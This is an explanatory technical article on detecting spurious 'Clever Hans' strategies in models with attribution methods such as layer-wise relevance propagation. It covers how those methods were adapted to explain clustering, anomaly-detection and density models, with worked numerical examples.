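# Explaining unsupervised models to detect spurious strategies: how classifier explanation methods were adapted to clustering, density and representation models

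## What is a spurious strategy, and how do classifier explanations expose one?

A model uses a spurious strategy when it reaches correct outputs from features that have no bearing on its purpose and that may change or disappear in a new setting. Machine-learning researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect or shortcut learning. To find such strategies, they use attribution methods, which divide a model's output among the features of its input (for an image, the pixels) and usually display the result as a heatmap. They first built these methods for classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. But many models in use are unsupervised, meaning that they learn without task labels and have no classes. They group data, flag unusual items, or turn images into vectors for other models to use. To explain them, researchers developed new methods from the ones for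 classifiers.

### The horse classifier

The best-known case involves photographs of horses. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 classes of object. One was a deep neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises an image by the statistics of many small patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two did about equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.60 percent for the network and 80.45 percent for the Fisher vector model. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images with the object above images without it.

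The network's heatmaps highlighted pixels on the horse. For the Fisher vector model, almost all the highlighting in one example was in the bottom-left corner, on a small copyright tag. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found similar tags in about a fifth of the benchmark's horse images. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer classified it as a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse.

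The tag appeared on one horse picture in five, so it cannot by itself explain an average precision of 80 percent. Many of the remaining pictures came from show-jumping events, and the heatmaps for those highlighted the hurdles. The model therefore relied on several spurious cues, of which the tag had the least to do with horses.

It is less clear whether the same model's strategy for boats is spurious. Its average precision on boats was 70.88 percent, against 77.20 for the network, and its heatmaps lay mostly on the water below the boat. It predicted "aeroplane" for a shipwreck on dry land. But most boats do float, and a person would also count water as evidence for a boat. Relying on water would do little harm in sorting holiday photos but a lot in surveying a dry dock. Lapuschkin and colleagues concede that even the link between tags and horses was real within that dataset. In their survey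 *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call such correlations spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift. On that account, whether a strategy is spurious depends on how the model is used and can't be determined from the model alone.

The stakes are higher in medicine. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific markers in the images. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the markers predicted it. The paper also mentions networks that predicted cancer from the staining practices of particular laboratories.

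### Why more test data would not have helped

Clever Hans was a horse who appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported alternating between trials in which the questioner knew the answer and trials in which nobody present did. When shown number cards, Hans was right in 98 percent of 42 trials when the questioner knew the answer and 8 percent of 49 trials when nobody did. To test addition, the horse's owner whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right. When Pfungst repeated the problems with the answers known, Hans got 29 out of 31 right.

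Pfungst then looked for the cue. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly 89 percent of the time when he could see the questioner and 6 percent when he could not, so the cue was visual. Without realizing it, questioners bent slightly forward to watch the hoof after posing a problem, then gave a tiny upward jerk of the head when the count reached the right number. Pfungst tested this by giving the signal on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20.

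If Pfungst had only asked Hans more new questions whose answers the questioner knew, Hans would have kept scoring above 90 percent, and the larger sample would have made everybody more confident. Testing on held-out data has the same weakness. Developers set aside part of their data, train the model on the rest, and measure its accuracy on the part they set aside. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not against one that relies on a cue running through the whole collection.

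Suppose a dataset has 500 photographs of horses and 500 of cars, and 100 of the horse photographs have a tag that no car photograph has. If the dataset is split randomly in half, each half will contain about 50 tagged horses and no tagged cars, so the rule "tag means horse" will be right every time it applies, in both training and testing. Test accuracy estimates how well a model will do on more data from the same source. It doesn't show how the model will do on data from a source where the tags are missing or where cars have them.

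This is why *overfitting* is an awkward word for the problem, although Lapuschkin and colleagues use it in quotation marks. *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes*, a study of programs meant to identify cancer-causing mutations, treats the problem as separate from overfitting, because a confounding feature can raise scores on both the training set and the test set. Tuning does not remove the problem either. Delzer and Bender point out that the validation data developers use to choose between versions of a model often contain the same correlation, with too few exceptions to guide the choice.

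A test set of untagged horses and tagged cars would expose the horse classifier, but somebody has to suspect the tag before they can build that test set, and for most of a decade nobody did. An attribution can raise that suspicion. In the horse case, the heatmap narrowed down where the cue was, as the blinders had for Pfungst, and editing the tags tested the cue, as his deliberate nod had. The second step matters as much as the first, because a heatmap alone only suggests what the classifier relies on.

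### How relevance travels back through a network

The heatmaps in the horse study came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP for classifiers that compute their output in layers. LRP aims to write the output f(x) as a sum of relevances, one for each pixel. A pixel's relevance is positive if it counted towards the class and negative if it counted against it.

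The procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass, which gives the activation of every neuron. The relevance of the output neuron is then simply the output itself. From there each neuron k hands its relevance down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k, and the sum runs over all the inputs of k. A neuron's relevance is the total relevance it receives from the layer above. The process repeats layer by layer down to the pixels.

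A toy network shows the arithmetic. It has two inputs: x₁ = 2, the strength of a tag-like pattern, and x₂ = 1, the strength of a mane-like pattern. Two hidden neurons and an output follow:

- h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) = 5
- h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 4x₂) = 2
- y = 3h₁ + h₂ = 17

The backward pass starts with the output of 17. h₁ contributed 15 of this and h₂ contributed 2, so those are their relevances. The tag supplied 4 of the 5 units flowing into h₁ and the mane supplied 1, so the tag receives 12 of h₁'s 15 and the mane receives 3. The tag contributed −2 to h₂ and the mane contributed +4, for a total of 2, so the tag receives −2 and the mane receives 4. The tag's share here is negative because it partly suppressed h₂. In total, the tag has a relevance of 10 and the mane has 7.

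The relevances sum to 17 at the output, at the hidden layer and at the inputs. This property, called conservation, lets us read each relevance as a share of the output. In practice it often holds only roughly, because some relevance is absorbed by bias terms (constants added inside a neuron) and by ε, a small constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero. For the Fisher vector heatmaps, including the one that revealed the copyright tag, Bach and colleagues set ε to 100. They knew this breaks conservation, but chose it because the resulting heatmaps did best in a test that disturbed image regions in order of relevance and measured how much the score fell.

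Conservation also does not determine how to divide the output. Another LRP rule counts only positive contributions. Under this rule, h₂ passes its whole relevance of 2 to the mane, and the final shares become 12 for the tag and 5 for the mane, which again total 17. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy. They also construct a conserving rule for a linear classifier that gives every input the same sign as the output, which is rarely believable. Finding the rule that best matches a given model's computation requires separate tests.

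Three other attribution methods recur in this literature. *Gradient times input* multiplies each feature by the rate at which the output changes with it. *Integrated gradients* averages that rate along a path from a chosen reference point to the actual input, and multiplies it by the feature's distance from the reference. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, measure how much the output changes when a feature joins a set of other features, averaged with fixed weights over all such sets. On the toy network the methods give these results:

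| Method | Tag | Mane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Gradient times input | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Integrated gradients, from an all-zero reference | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Shapley values, absent features set to zero | 11 | 6 | 17 |

Three of the rows match because the network has no biases and its neurons output either zero or a weighted sum. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) shows that the basic LRP rule, gradient times input, and integrated gradients from zero all give the same result in such networks. The Shapley figure differs because it averages the 12 that the tag adds to the output when it comes first and the 10 it adds when the mane is already there, which gives 11.

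The attributions also depend on the reference point. If integrated gradients starts from the same picture without the tag, where the output is 7, it assigns the remaining 10 entirely to the tag and nothing to the mane. These attributions are correct, but they measure something different, namely what the tag added to this particular picture.

Speed also matters when screening many images. On one standard image network, Samek and colleagues measured about 204 LRP explanations per second, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for a method that covers one patch of the image at a time. Someone still has to look at the heatmaps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues built spectral relevance analysis, which sorts them automatically.

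### Deep Taylor decomposition

LRP began as a set of plausible rules, and deep Taylor decomposition supplies a derivation for many of them. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a nearby reference point plus one term for each input, which is the slope at that point times the change in the input. If the function is zero at the reference point, only these terms remain, and they form an attribution. This works badly for a whole deep network because the slope changes erratically between points, and a nearby point with zero output may be an image that looks the same to a person but is altered just enough to change the network's output. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore makes a separate expansion at each neuron, where the function is simple, and uses the terms as the relevances passed down to that neuron's inputs.

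In the toy network, h₂ is zero at the origin and also at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0.5. Expanding at the origin (with slopes from the side where the neuron is active) gives −2 for the tag and 4 for the mane, as in the basic rule. At the other point, only the mane differs from its actual value. The difference is 0.5 and the slope is 4, so the mane gets 2 and the tag gets 0, as in the positive-only rule. Choosing between LRP rules therefore means choosing what to compare each neuron's input with. The same idea applies to models very different from classifiers, provided that someone can find suitable reference points for them.

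### Models without classes

Unsupervised models come in three broad kinds. Clustering models sort data into groups of similar items, and medical researchers use them to look for new subtypes of cancer. Density models estimate how common data like a given item are, and anomaly detectors score how far an item departs from the training data. Factories use anomaly detectors to catch defective products, since defects are rare and too varied to collect labelled examples of each. Representation models, or encoders, turn an input into a vector, called an embedding, that other models can use. A hospital with few labelled X-rays of a new disease can run them through a ready-made encoder and train a small classifier on the embeddings. Encoders that learn by matching images to their captions also count as unsupervised here, because nobody labelled the images for the task.

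Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, argue that a spurious strategy can do wider damage in an unsupervised model than in a classifier. Every downstream model built on a flawed encoder's embeddings can inherit the flaw, and the people who build those models may never inspect the encoder. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports spurious strategies, in at least some cases, in every anomaly detector examined. But there are three obstacles to running LRP directly on these models.

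One difficulty with unsupervised models is that they have no class score to explain. A classifier's score is a single number with a natural zero, where the evidence for and against the class balances. A clustering returns a group label, which is not a quantity that can be divided among pixels. An encoder returns a long list of numbers, none of which stands for "horse" or "pneumonia". The similarity between two embeddings is a single number, but it depends on two inputs, so assigning relevance to the pixels of only one image would leave out the other image's contribution. Researchers therefore have to choose which quantity to explain first.

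Many unsupervised models are also not neural networks, so they have no layers for relevance to pass through. The k-means algorithm, a standard way of clustering, assigns each item to the nearest of several centres. Kernel density estimation adds up an item's closeness to stored examples. Samek and colleagues note that such shallow methods remain popular for clustering and anomaly detection. They describe rewriting the original model as a neural network that computes the same function, with no retraining, which they call neuralization. One could instead train a neural network to imitate the model and explain the imitation, but any mismatch between the two would become an error in the explanation.

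The last obstacle is that unsupervised models have no labels to show which features they should use. A classifier trained to recognize horses clearly shouldn't rely on a copyright tag, since the tag is not part of the horse. But when a clustering proposes a new cancer subtype, nobody knows beforehand which genes should distinguish it, so relevance on an unexpected gene could reflect a real discovery or just the laboratory that processed the samples. Encoders are even harder to judge because the downstream task may not exist yet. For example, a hospital's annotation in the corner of an X-ray is a valid feature for sorting films by origin but is spurious for detecting pneumonia.

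## How can a cluster assignment be explained?

K-means assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest centroid, which is the average of the cluster's members. Knowing which centroid is nearest doesn't tell us which of the point's features put it closer to that centroid than to the others. To identify these features, Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, define a score for how firmly a point belongs to its cluster, rewrite the clustering as a neural network that computes this score, and run LRP on the network.

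### A score for membership

Since a cluster label can't be divided among features, the method needs a graded score. A common way to get one is to turn distances into probabilities. If o_k is the squared distance from a point x to the centroid of cluster k, the probability of cluster c is

P(c) = exp(−β·o_c) / Σ exp(−β·o_k)

where the sum runs over all clusters. The constant β, called the stiffness, controls how strongly the nearest centroid dominates.

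This probability is a poor target for explanation because it saturates. Suppose β is 1 and there are two clusters. If the squared distance to the other centroid exceeds the squared distance to the point's own centroid by 5, the probability is 99.3 percent. Doubling that margin to 10 raises the probability only to 99.995 percent, so a method based on slopes would attribute almost nothing for the points that belong most clearly to their cluster.

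Kauffmann and colleagues therefore explain the logit, which is the logarithm of P(c) / (1 − P(c)). It is 5 for the first point and 10 for the second, and it is zero when the evidence for and against membership balances. Substituting the formula for P(c) gives

f_c = −log Σ exp(−β·(o_k − o_c))

where the sum now runs only over the competing clusters. Apart from a factor of β, this is a soft minimum, a smooth version of the minimum in which the smallest values dominate. The values here are the margins o_k − o_c, one for each competitor. A point belongs firmly to c if even the closest competing centroid is much farther away than c's own.

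### K-means as a two-layer network

Each margin is a difference of two squared distances, ‖x − μ_k‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖², where μ_k and μ_c are the centroids. When we multiply this out, the ‖x‖² terms cancel and leave

h_k = 2(μ_c − μ_k)·x + ‖μ_k‖² − ‖μ_c‖²

This is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is what a neuron computes. Its weights are 2(μ_c − μ_k) and its bias is ‖μ_k‖² − ‖μ_c‖². The neuralized model has one such neuron for each competitor, and a second layer that takes the soft minimum. All its parameters come from the centroids, so it needs no training. By contrast, the TELL network in *XAI Beyond Classification* is a differentiable version of k-means that learns the clustering itself.

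For example, take centroids c = (0, 0), k = (4, 0) and l = (0, 2), and the point x = (0.5, 0.2), which belongs to c:

- h_k = −8 × 0.5 + 16 = 12
- h_l = −4 × 0.2 + 4 = 3.2

With β at 1, the soft minimum is just under 3.2 and the probability of c is about 96 percent.

In the version published in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, Kauffmann and colleagues changed the second layer to take an ordinary minimum. This fixes a small mismatch between the logit and the cluster boundary. The logit is zero where the probability is 50 percent, which isn't the boundary when there are three or more clusters. For example, a point equally far from three centroids lies on the boundary, but its probability is one third and its logit is −0.69. The ordinary minimum is zero there, and it is positive exactly where k-means assigns a point to cluster c.

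### From the score back to the features

The backward pass first divides the score among the competitors:

R_k = f_c · exp(−β·h_k) / Σ exp(−β·h_j)

Competing clusters with small margins get most of the relevance. Kauffmann and colleagues derived this rule by deep Taylor decomposition, using a reference point at which every margin is smaller by the same amount. In the example with β at 1, l receives 99.98 percent of the relevance and k almost none, which makes sense because x is far from being assigned to k.

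However, the split depends on β. In the journal version, β no longer affects the score, only the redistribution, and Kauffmann and colleagues set it to one divided by the average score in the dataset. If that average were 3.2, k would receive 6 percent. If β were zero, the two competitors would get equal shares. They prove that this equal split gives the Shapley values of the minimum, with zero margins as the reference. This only weakly supports the rule as people use it, with β above zero. With only two clusters, though, the whole explanation is a Shapley value whatever β is.

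The next step divides l's relevance among the features, and here the choice of reference point matters a great deal. The simplest rule in the 2019 version uses the origin, so each feature gets its value times its weight and the bias absorbs the rest. The journal version uses the midpoint between the two centroids, which for c and l is (0, 1). For the relevance arriving through l, rounded to one decimal, the two choices give:

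| Reference point | First feature | Second feature | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 0 | −0.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Midpoint of c and l | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |

The analyst wanted to know why x is in c and not in l. With the midpoint as reference, the second feature counts in favor of c because it is 0.8 below the boundary, and each unit counts for 4. With the origin as reference, the same feature appears to count against membership in c. That arithmetic is also right, because the origin happens to be c's centroid and moving from there to x brings the point slightly closer to l.

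Using the origin as the reference point also makes the explanation depend on the units. Suppose the second feature is a temperature in degrees Celsius. Converting it to kelvins leaves every cluster unchanged, but the feature's relevance goes from −0.8 to −1,093.4, and the bias offsets the change. Using the midpoint instead keeps the relevance at 3.2 in both units.

The midpoint isn't always the best reference point. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) extended neuralization to support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*. They varied the reference point between the origin, which was the average input in their standardized data, and the midpoint between two examples of opposite classes. Intermediate positions did best in their feature-removal tests. Explanations adjusted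 well to sharp boundaries when the reference was near the midpoint, while a reference closer to the origin suited smooth boundaries where many examples compete.

### Curved boundaries

Standard k-means can only separate two clusters with a straight boundary. Kernel k-means allows curved boundaries by comparing a point with the individual members of a cluster, using a similarity that decreases with distance, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²). Kauffmann and colleagues show that the distance to a cluster is then, up to a constant, a soft minimum of the squared distances to its members, so a point is far from the cluster only if it is far from all of them.

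The obvious network for this has four layers, which compute the squared distance to every member, take a soft minimum within each cluster, subtract the result for c from each competitor's result, and take a soft minimum over the competitors. Kauffmann and colleagues call this version naive. Its output is correct, but its first layer is no longer linear, so its neurons do not correspond to directions in the input along which relevance can be propagated.

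Their improved network relies on the fact that a difference between two minima can be rewritten in terms of pairwise differences:

min(a_j) − min(b_i) = min over j of max over i of (a_j − b_i)

Suppose a point's squared distances are 9 and 5 to two members of a competing cluster, and 2 and 4 to two members of its own cluster. The left side is 5 − 2 = 3. On the right side, the largest difference is 7 for the first competing member and 3 for the second, and the smaller of these is also 3. The same identity holds for soft minima and maxima. Each first-layer neuron now compares one member of c with one member of a competitor, and this comparison is again a linear function with a clear direction. Three pooling layers then combine the results.

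The improved network is larger than the naive one. With 20 clusters of 10 members each, the naive network needs 200 distances, while the improved one needs 1,900 comparisons to explain membership in a single cluster. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the cluster size, so Kauffmann and colleagues summarise each cluster by about 10 representative points. In the journal version, the improved network computes exactly the same function as standard kernel k-means only if the clusters are equally spread out in the kernel's feature space. If one cluster is much tighter than another, the boundaries can differ.

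Deep k-means is easier to handle. It runs k-means on the output activations of a neural network, so the two k-means layers go on top of the existing network. Relevance flows back through these two layers to the activations, and from there to the pixels by the usual LRP rules.

### Digits, newsgroups and market states

Kauffmann and colleagues first tried the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They fixed the clusters to the ten digit classes in advance, so the experiment tested the explanations, not the discovery of clusters. Standard k-means, with the average image of each digit as its centroid, put 63 percent of digits in the right cluster. The kernel and deep versions got more than 90 percent right, and their heatmaps followed the digits more closely. For a 3, the relevance was concentrated in two empty areas at the left edge that would turn the 3 into an 8 if filled.

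Since each competitor has its own neuron, the relevance passing through each one can also be kept separate. For a 0, the relevance from competitor 1 formed a vertical bar, and the relevance from competitor 3 formed a stroke at the top. For a 3, competitor 5 mattered a lot, and its relevance highlighted the top of the digit. This separation could help detect spurious strategies. For example, a laboratory's staining colour might separate a proposed cancer subtype from just one other subtype, and a heatmap that pools all competitors could hide this.

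The 20newsgroups dataset, which contains messages from 20 public mailing lists from around 1996, was a harder test because the clusters could change from their starting assignments. Kauffmann and colleagues represented each message by the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that encode a word's meaning. They started kernel k-means with the true mailing lists as clusters, but the algorithm regrouped the messages into clusters with a purity of 45 percent. Purity measures how far each cluster consists of messages from a single list, so this was a bad clustering by the usual standard.

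Averaging word vectors is a linear operation, so it can be merged with the network's first layer to compute a relevance for each word. The explanations suggested that two messages from different lists had landed in the same cluster because of "evidence", together with words such as "court", "warrant" and "illegal". Another pair, one about motorcycle specifications and one offering a car rack for bikes, shared "bike", "car" and various brand names.

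The journal version repeats the experiment with a different measure, the adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance agreement. The clustering scored 32 percent, but the same model with its assignments fixed to the true lists reached only 45 percent, so part of the low score comes from how hard the lists are to tell apart with this model. One of the new examples reflects less well on the clustering than Kauffmann and colleagues suggest. A message about the planet Mercury shares a cluster with a message from an atheism list, and the explanation highlights physics words such as "Einstein" and "atoms". But the atheism-list message mentions atoms only to argue that morals, unlike atoms, can't be observed. The explanation shows that the model grouped the messages by vocabulary, which is fine for finding texts that mention physics but arguably a spurious strategy for sorting arguments by subject.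 A few hand-picked messages can't show how common either kind of case is.

Wand, Heßler and Kamps (2022), in *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500*, offer a more systematic check. They described each trading day between 1992 and 2012 by 45 correlations between ten sectors of the US economy, and sorted the days into eight clusters with k-means. They then used the journal version's rules to find, for each cluster, the correlation that most often ranked as the most relevant. Small neural networks given only these eight correlations predicted 89.5 percent of the cluster assignments, clearly more than networks given eight of the other correlations, chosen at random.

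The relevances therefore carry information about the clusters. However, k-means also uses the other 37 correlations to compute distances. A few of the 45 correlations can substitute for many because they depend heavily on one another.

### Clustering what a network computes

The same method can show how a trained network represents an image. Kauffmann and colleagues took VGG-16, an image classifier with five blocks of layers, and treated the activations at each location in the image as one data point. They ran k-means with eight clusters on these points and traced each cluster back to the pixels, summarizing hundreds of neurons in eight heatmaps.

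For a drawing of a spiral, the clusters after the third block corresponded to edges at particular angles, and those after the fourth corresponded to curves. For a painting of dogs playing poker, the third block had clusters for the green background and the dogs' fur. The fifth block had clusters for the lamp, a picture on the wall, and the dogs. The dog cluster covered only the dogs' most distinctive parts and no longer their fur. Some clusters in the last block produced only faint heatmaps, and for the spiral they seemed meaningless.

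Later work builds on this idea, using clusters to interpret another model. *Cluster Paths* (2025) clusters the activations at several layers and summarises an input by the sequence of clusters it passes through, on the hypothesis that the network treats inputs with the same sequence alike. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) uses the same eight-cluster setup to measure how much relevance flows jointly through a cluster in an early block and one in a late block. However, k-means set to eight clusters will return eight whether or not the network represents eight distinct things.

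### Replacing the clustering with a tree

Another approach is to make the clustering simple enough to explain without a heatmap. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2020) uses a small decision tree in which each split compares one feature with a threshold and each leaf is a cluster. A tree with k leaves explains any assignment using at most k − 1 features, however many the data have.

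In the three-centroid example, a tree could first test whether the first feature is at most 2, and then whether the second is at most 1. The point x passes both tests and is assigned to c, so the reason for its assignment is easy to follow. But k-means separates k from l along a diagonal, a boundary this tree cannot reproduce. For example, the point (2.2, 2) is closer to l, but the tree assigns it to k.

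K-means tries to minimise the total squared distance between points and their cluster centres, so Dasgupta and colleagues measure how much such disagreements matter by comparing the tree's total with the best possible one. An ordinary decision tree trained on the k-means labels can be arbitrarily worse by this measure. In their example, 500 points lie near (−2, 0), another 500 near (2, 0), and two stray points far above them, one over each group. The best three clusters are the two groups and the stray pair. The standard algorithm ID3 splits the two big groups first, which also separates the stray points. With only three leaves, at least one stray point then has to share a cluster with a big group, and the tree's total grows without limit as the stray points move farther away.

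Their algorithm starts from a set of k-means centres. At each step it picks the threshold that separates the fewest points from their centres, sets those points aside, and continues on each side until every leaf has one centre. For two clusters, some single threshold always keeps the sum of squared distances to the centres within four times the optimum. For k clusters, the guaranteed factor grows with k².

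Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, lowered this to the order of k·ln ln k, close to the known lower limit of order k. For k-medians, a variant that uses absolute distances, they proved that the factor is at most 1 + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1)), or about 3.6 for eight clusters. These factors describe the worst case. The analysis in *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) supports the intuition that well-separated clusters are easier to capture with a tree. Larger trees can reproduce a k-means clustering exactly, but they arguably explain less, as *SpEx* (2025) acknowledges.

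Whether a tree is preferable depends on whether analysts still use the original clustering. If they adopt the tree as their clustering, its rules fully explain each assignment. If they keep the k-means clusters and use the tree only to interpret them, the tree may omit a spurious cue that k-means relies on, or introduce one that k-means does not use. Trees also need features that are meaningful individually, such as age or blood pressure, because a threshold on a single pixel would tell a radiologist very little.

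### Density-based and hierarchical clusterings

Some clustering methods have no centroids. In DBSCAN, a popular density-based method, a point is a core point if enough other points lie within a fixed radius of it. DBSCAN links neighbouring core points into clusters of any shape, and labels a point as noise if no core point lies within that radius. It therefore provides no probability or distance to a centre from which to build a logit.

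Kauffmann and colleagues suggest fitting a kernel k-means model to the boundaries of such a clustering and explaining that model. They argue that because this model is also based on distances between points, it needs less adjustment than a general classifier and is therefore less likely to add or remove a spurious strategy. This is plausible, but their benchmark covers only k-means-type models, and the fitted model still only approximates the original clustering.

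*ExDBSCAN* (Matthews, Zimek and colleagues, 2026) avoids the imitation by searching instead for counterfactuals, meaning small changes to a point that would move it into a given cluster. With the clustering held fixed, a changed point belongs to a cluster if it lies within the radius of one of the cluster's core points. The method therefore picks several core points that are close to the original point but far from one another along paths through the cluster, and places a counterfactual near each. On 30 tabular datasets, every counterfactual landed in the intended cluster, as the construction guarantees.

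For k-means, a counterfactual and an attribution can identify the same feature. The smallest change that moves x out of cluster c raises its second feature from 0.2 to 1, and the attribution also assigns nearly all the relevance to that feature. But the counterfactual gives the size of the change needed, while the attribution divides the existing margin among the features. For a point that DBSCAN labels as noise, a counterfactual shows how the point could join a cluster, but it shows only indirectly which features isolate the point.

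Hierarchical clustering, which splits data into groups and then splits the groups again, has received less attention. Wand and colleagues replaced the hierarchical k-means of earlier market studies with standard k-means so that they could use neuralization. They propose returning to hierarchical k-means and explaining each split separately. If a split is a two-cluster k-means, each cluster has only one competitor, so there is no minimum over competitors to redistribute relevance through, and β has no effect.

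## How can an anomaly score or density estimate be explained?

Unlike a clustering, an anomaly detector already returns a number, but dividing that number among the features isn't always useful. Density models return a probability density, which levels off near zero far from the training data, much as a cluster probability levels off near 100 percent. If the density at a point is e^−d, where d is the squared distance to the nearest training example, then it is about 0.00005 at d = 10 and about 0.000000002 at d = 20. Both densities are practically zero, even though the second point is far more anomalous.

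*Towards Explaining Anomalies* (Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon, 2018) therefore explains the negative logarithm of the density, which is 10 for the first point and 20 for the second. The paper develops the method for one-class support vector machines, which learn what normal data look like from normal examples alone. Later work extended it to autoencoders and deep networks.

### From a density to distances

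A one-class support vector machine selects some training examples, gives each a weight, and adds up an input's similarity to them. Kernel density estimation (KDE) does the same with all the training examples and equal weights. If similarity falls off as a Gaussian, the negative logarithm of the KDE density is, up to constants,

o(x) = −(1/γ) · log Σ exp(−γ‖x − x_j‖²)

where the sum runs over the training points x_j and γ is the stiffness. This is the soft minimum of squared distances that kernel k-means uses for a single cluster, with the whole training set as the cluster.

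If two training points differ from x by (2, 0) and (0, 3) and γ is 1, the squared distances are 4 and 9, so the score is −log(e^−4 + e^−9), or about 3.99. The backward pass first divides this score among the training points, giving each a share R_j proportional to exp(−γ‖x − x_j‖²). The same rule divides a cluster score among competitors.

The nearer point gets 99.3 percent, or about 3.97, and the other gets 0.03. Each point's share then goes to the features in proportion to their squared differences:

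R_i = Σ R_j · (x_i − x_ji)² / ‖x − x_j‖²

The nearer point differs from x only in the first feature, so that feature receives about 3.97 and the second receives 0.03. If the nearer point differed from x by (2, 1) instead, the first feature would receive four fifths of that point's share.

The second feature gets so little, despite having the larger difference (3 against 2), because x only has to be close to one training point to count as normal. The shortest way to get there is to change the first feature.

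The two steps use different reference points. As with k-means, the first step's reference point lowers every value in the soft minimum by the same amount, which here is the score. In the example, the squared distances 4 and 9 become about 0.007 and 5.007. No input can be at these distances, about 0.08 and 2.24, from two training points that are 3.6 apart. Deep Taylor decomposition allows this because it expands each layer separately, but the first step therefore doesn't compare x with any possible input.

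A first-order Taylor expansion gives nothing in the second step, because the reference is the training point, where the squared distance has a slope of zero. Kauffmann and colleagues used integrated gradients along the line from the training point to x, while *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* used the second-order terms of the expansion. Both methods give the squared differences.

Squared differences are never negative, so a heatmap of this kind shows where an input deviates but not in which direction. A missing feature can count as much as an extra one. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a detector on messages that annotators had judged free of personal attacks, and described each message by the words it contained. In a sarcastic message that began with "Fantastic", that word received the most relevance because it was rare in the neutral messages. Words missing from the message,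 such as "the", "to" and "and", also received some relevance because most messages contain them.

The same approach does not explain why an input is normal. The density around a single training point falls off equally in every direction from its peak, so no feature is more responsible than another for the high density there. Kauffmann and colleagues instead explain normality by listing the training examples that the input resembles.

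They also require an anomaly score to grow with plain Euclidean distance, which rules out a Gaussian model that learns how much each feature varies. To show why, they trained detectors on images with one kind of handwritten digit on the left and a blank right half, then tested them on images with a wrong digit on the left and another digit on the right. The support vector machine's explanation covered both halves, while the Gaussian's covered mostly the right. They count this as a failure of the Gaussian, but its explanation does reflect how the model scores the image, and ink where there has never been any is arguably more surprising than ink in a slightly different place. Plain distance also assumes that the features are on comparable scales. In a table with age in years and income in euros, income would dominate both the score and the explanation unless somebody rescaled the columns.

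### Features, distance and pooling

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* fits three families of detector into one scheme. The model extracts features, measures one or more distances, and pools the distances into a score. Not every model needs all three steps:

| Model | Features | Distance to | Pooling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | The input itself | Every training point | Soft minimum | −(1/γ) log Σ exp(−γ‖x − x_j‖²) |
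| Autoencoder | The input itself | The reconstruction r(x) | None | ‖x − r(x)‖² |
| Deep one-class model | Network output φ(x) | A fixed centre | None | ‖φ(x)‖² |

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. Developers train it on normal data and expect it to rebuild anomalies badly, so they use the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. There is only one distance, so the backward pass starts at the distance step and gives each feature its own squared error:

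R_i = (x_i − r_i(x))²

This rule treats r(x) as a constant, even though the network computed it from x, so no relevance passes through the autoencoder. The explanation is therefore identical to the residual map, the pixel-by-pixel error that engineers already look at.

A deep one-class model is a network trained to map normal data close to a centre, and its anomaly score is the squared distance from that centre. The explanation scheme places the centre at the origin, so the score is the sum of the squared output coordinates, and each coordinate φ_k(x) receives relevance φ_k(x)². Ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) then carries this relevance back through the network to the pixels.

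The usual LRP rules assume that a neuron's relevance is proportional to its activation, but here each coordinate's relevance is its square. The paper therefore splits the square function into many thin pieces, each of which is linear once it switches on. Expanding each piece near its switching point divides its relevance among the contributing neurons in the same proportions, so the pieces add up to the basic LRP rule. For example, a coordinate of 3 has a relevance of 9, so two neurons that contributed 2 and 1 to it receive 6 and 3.

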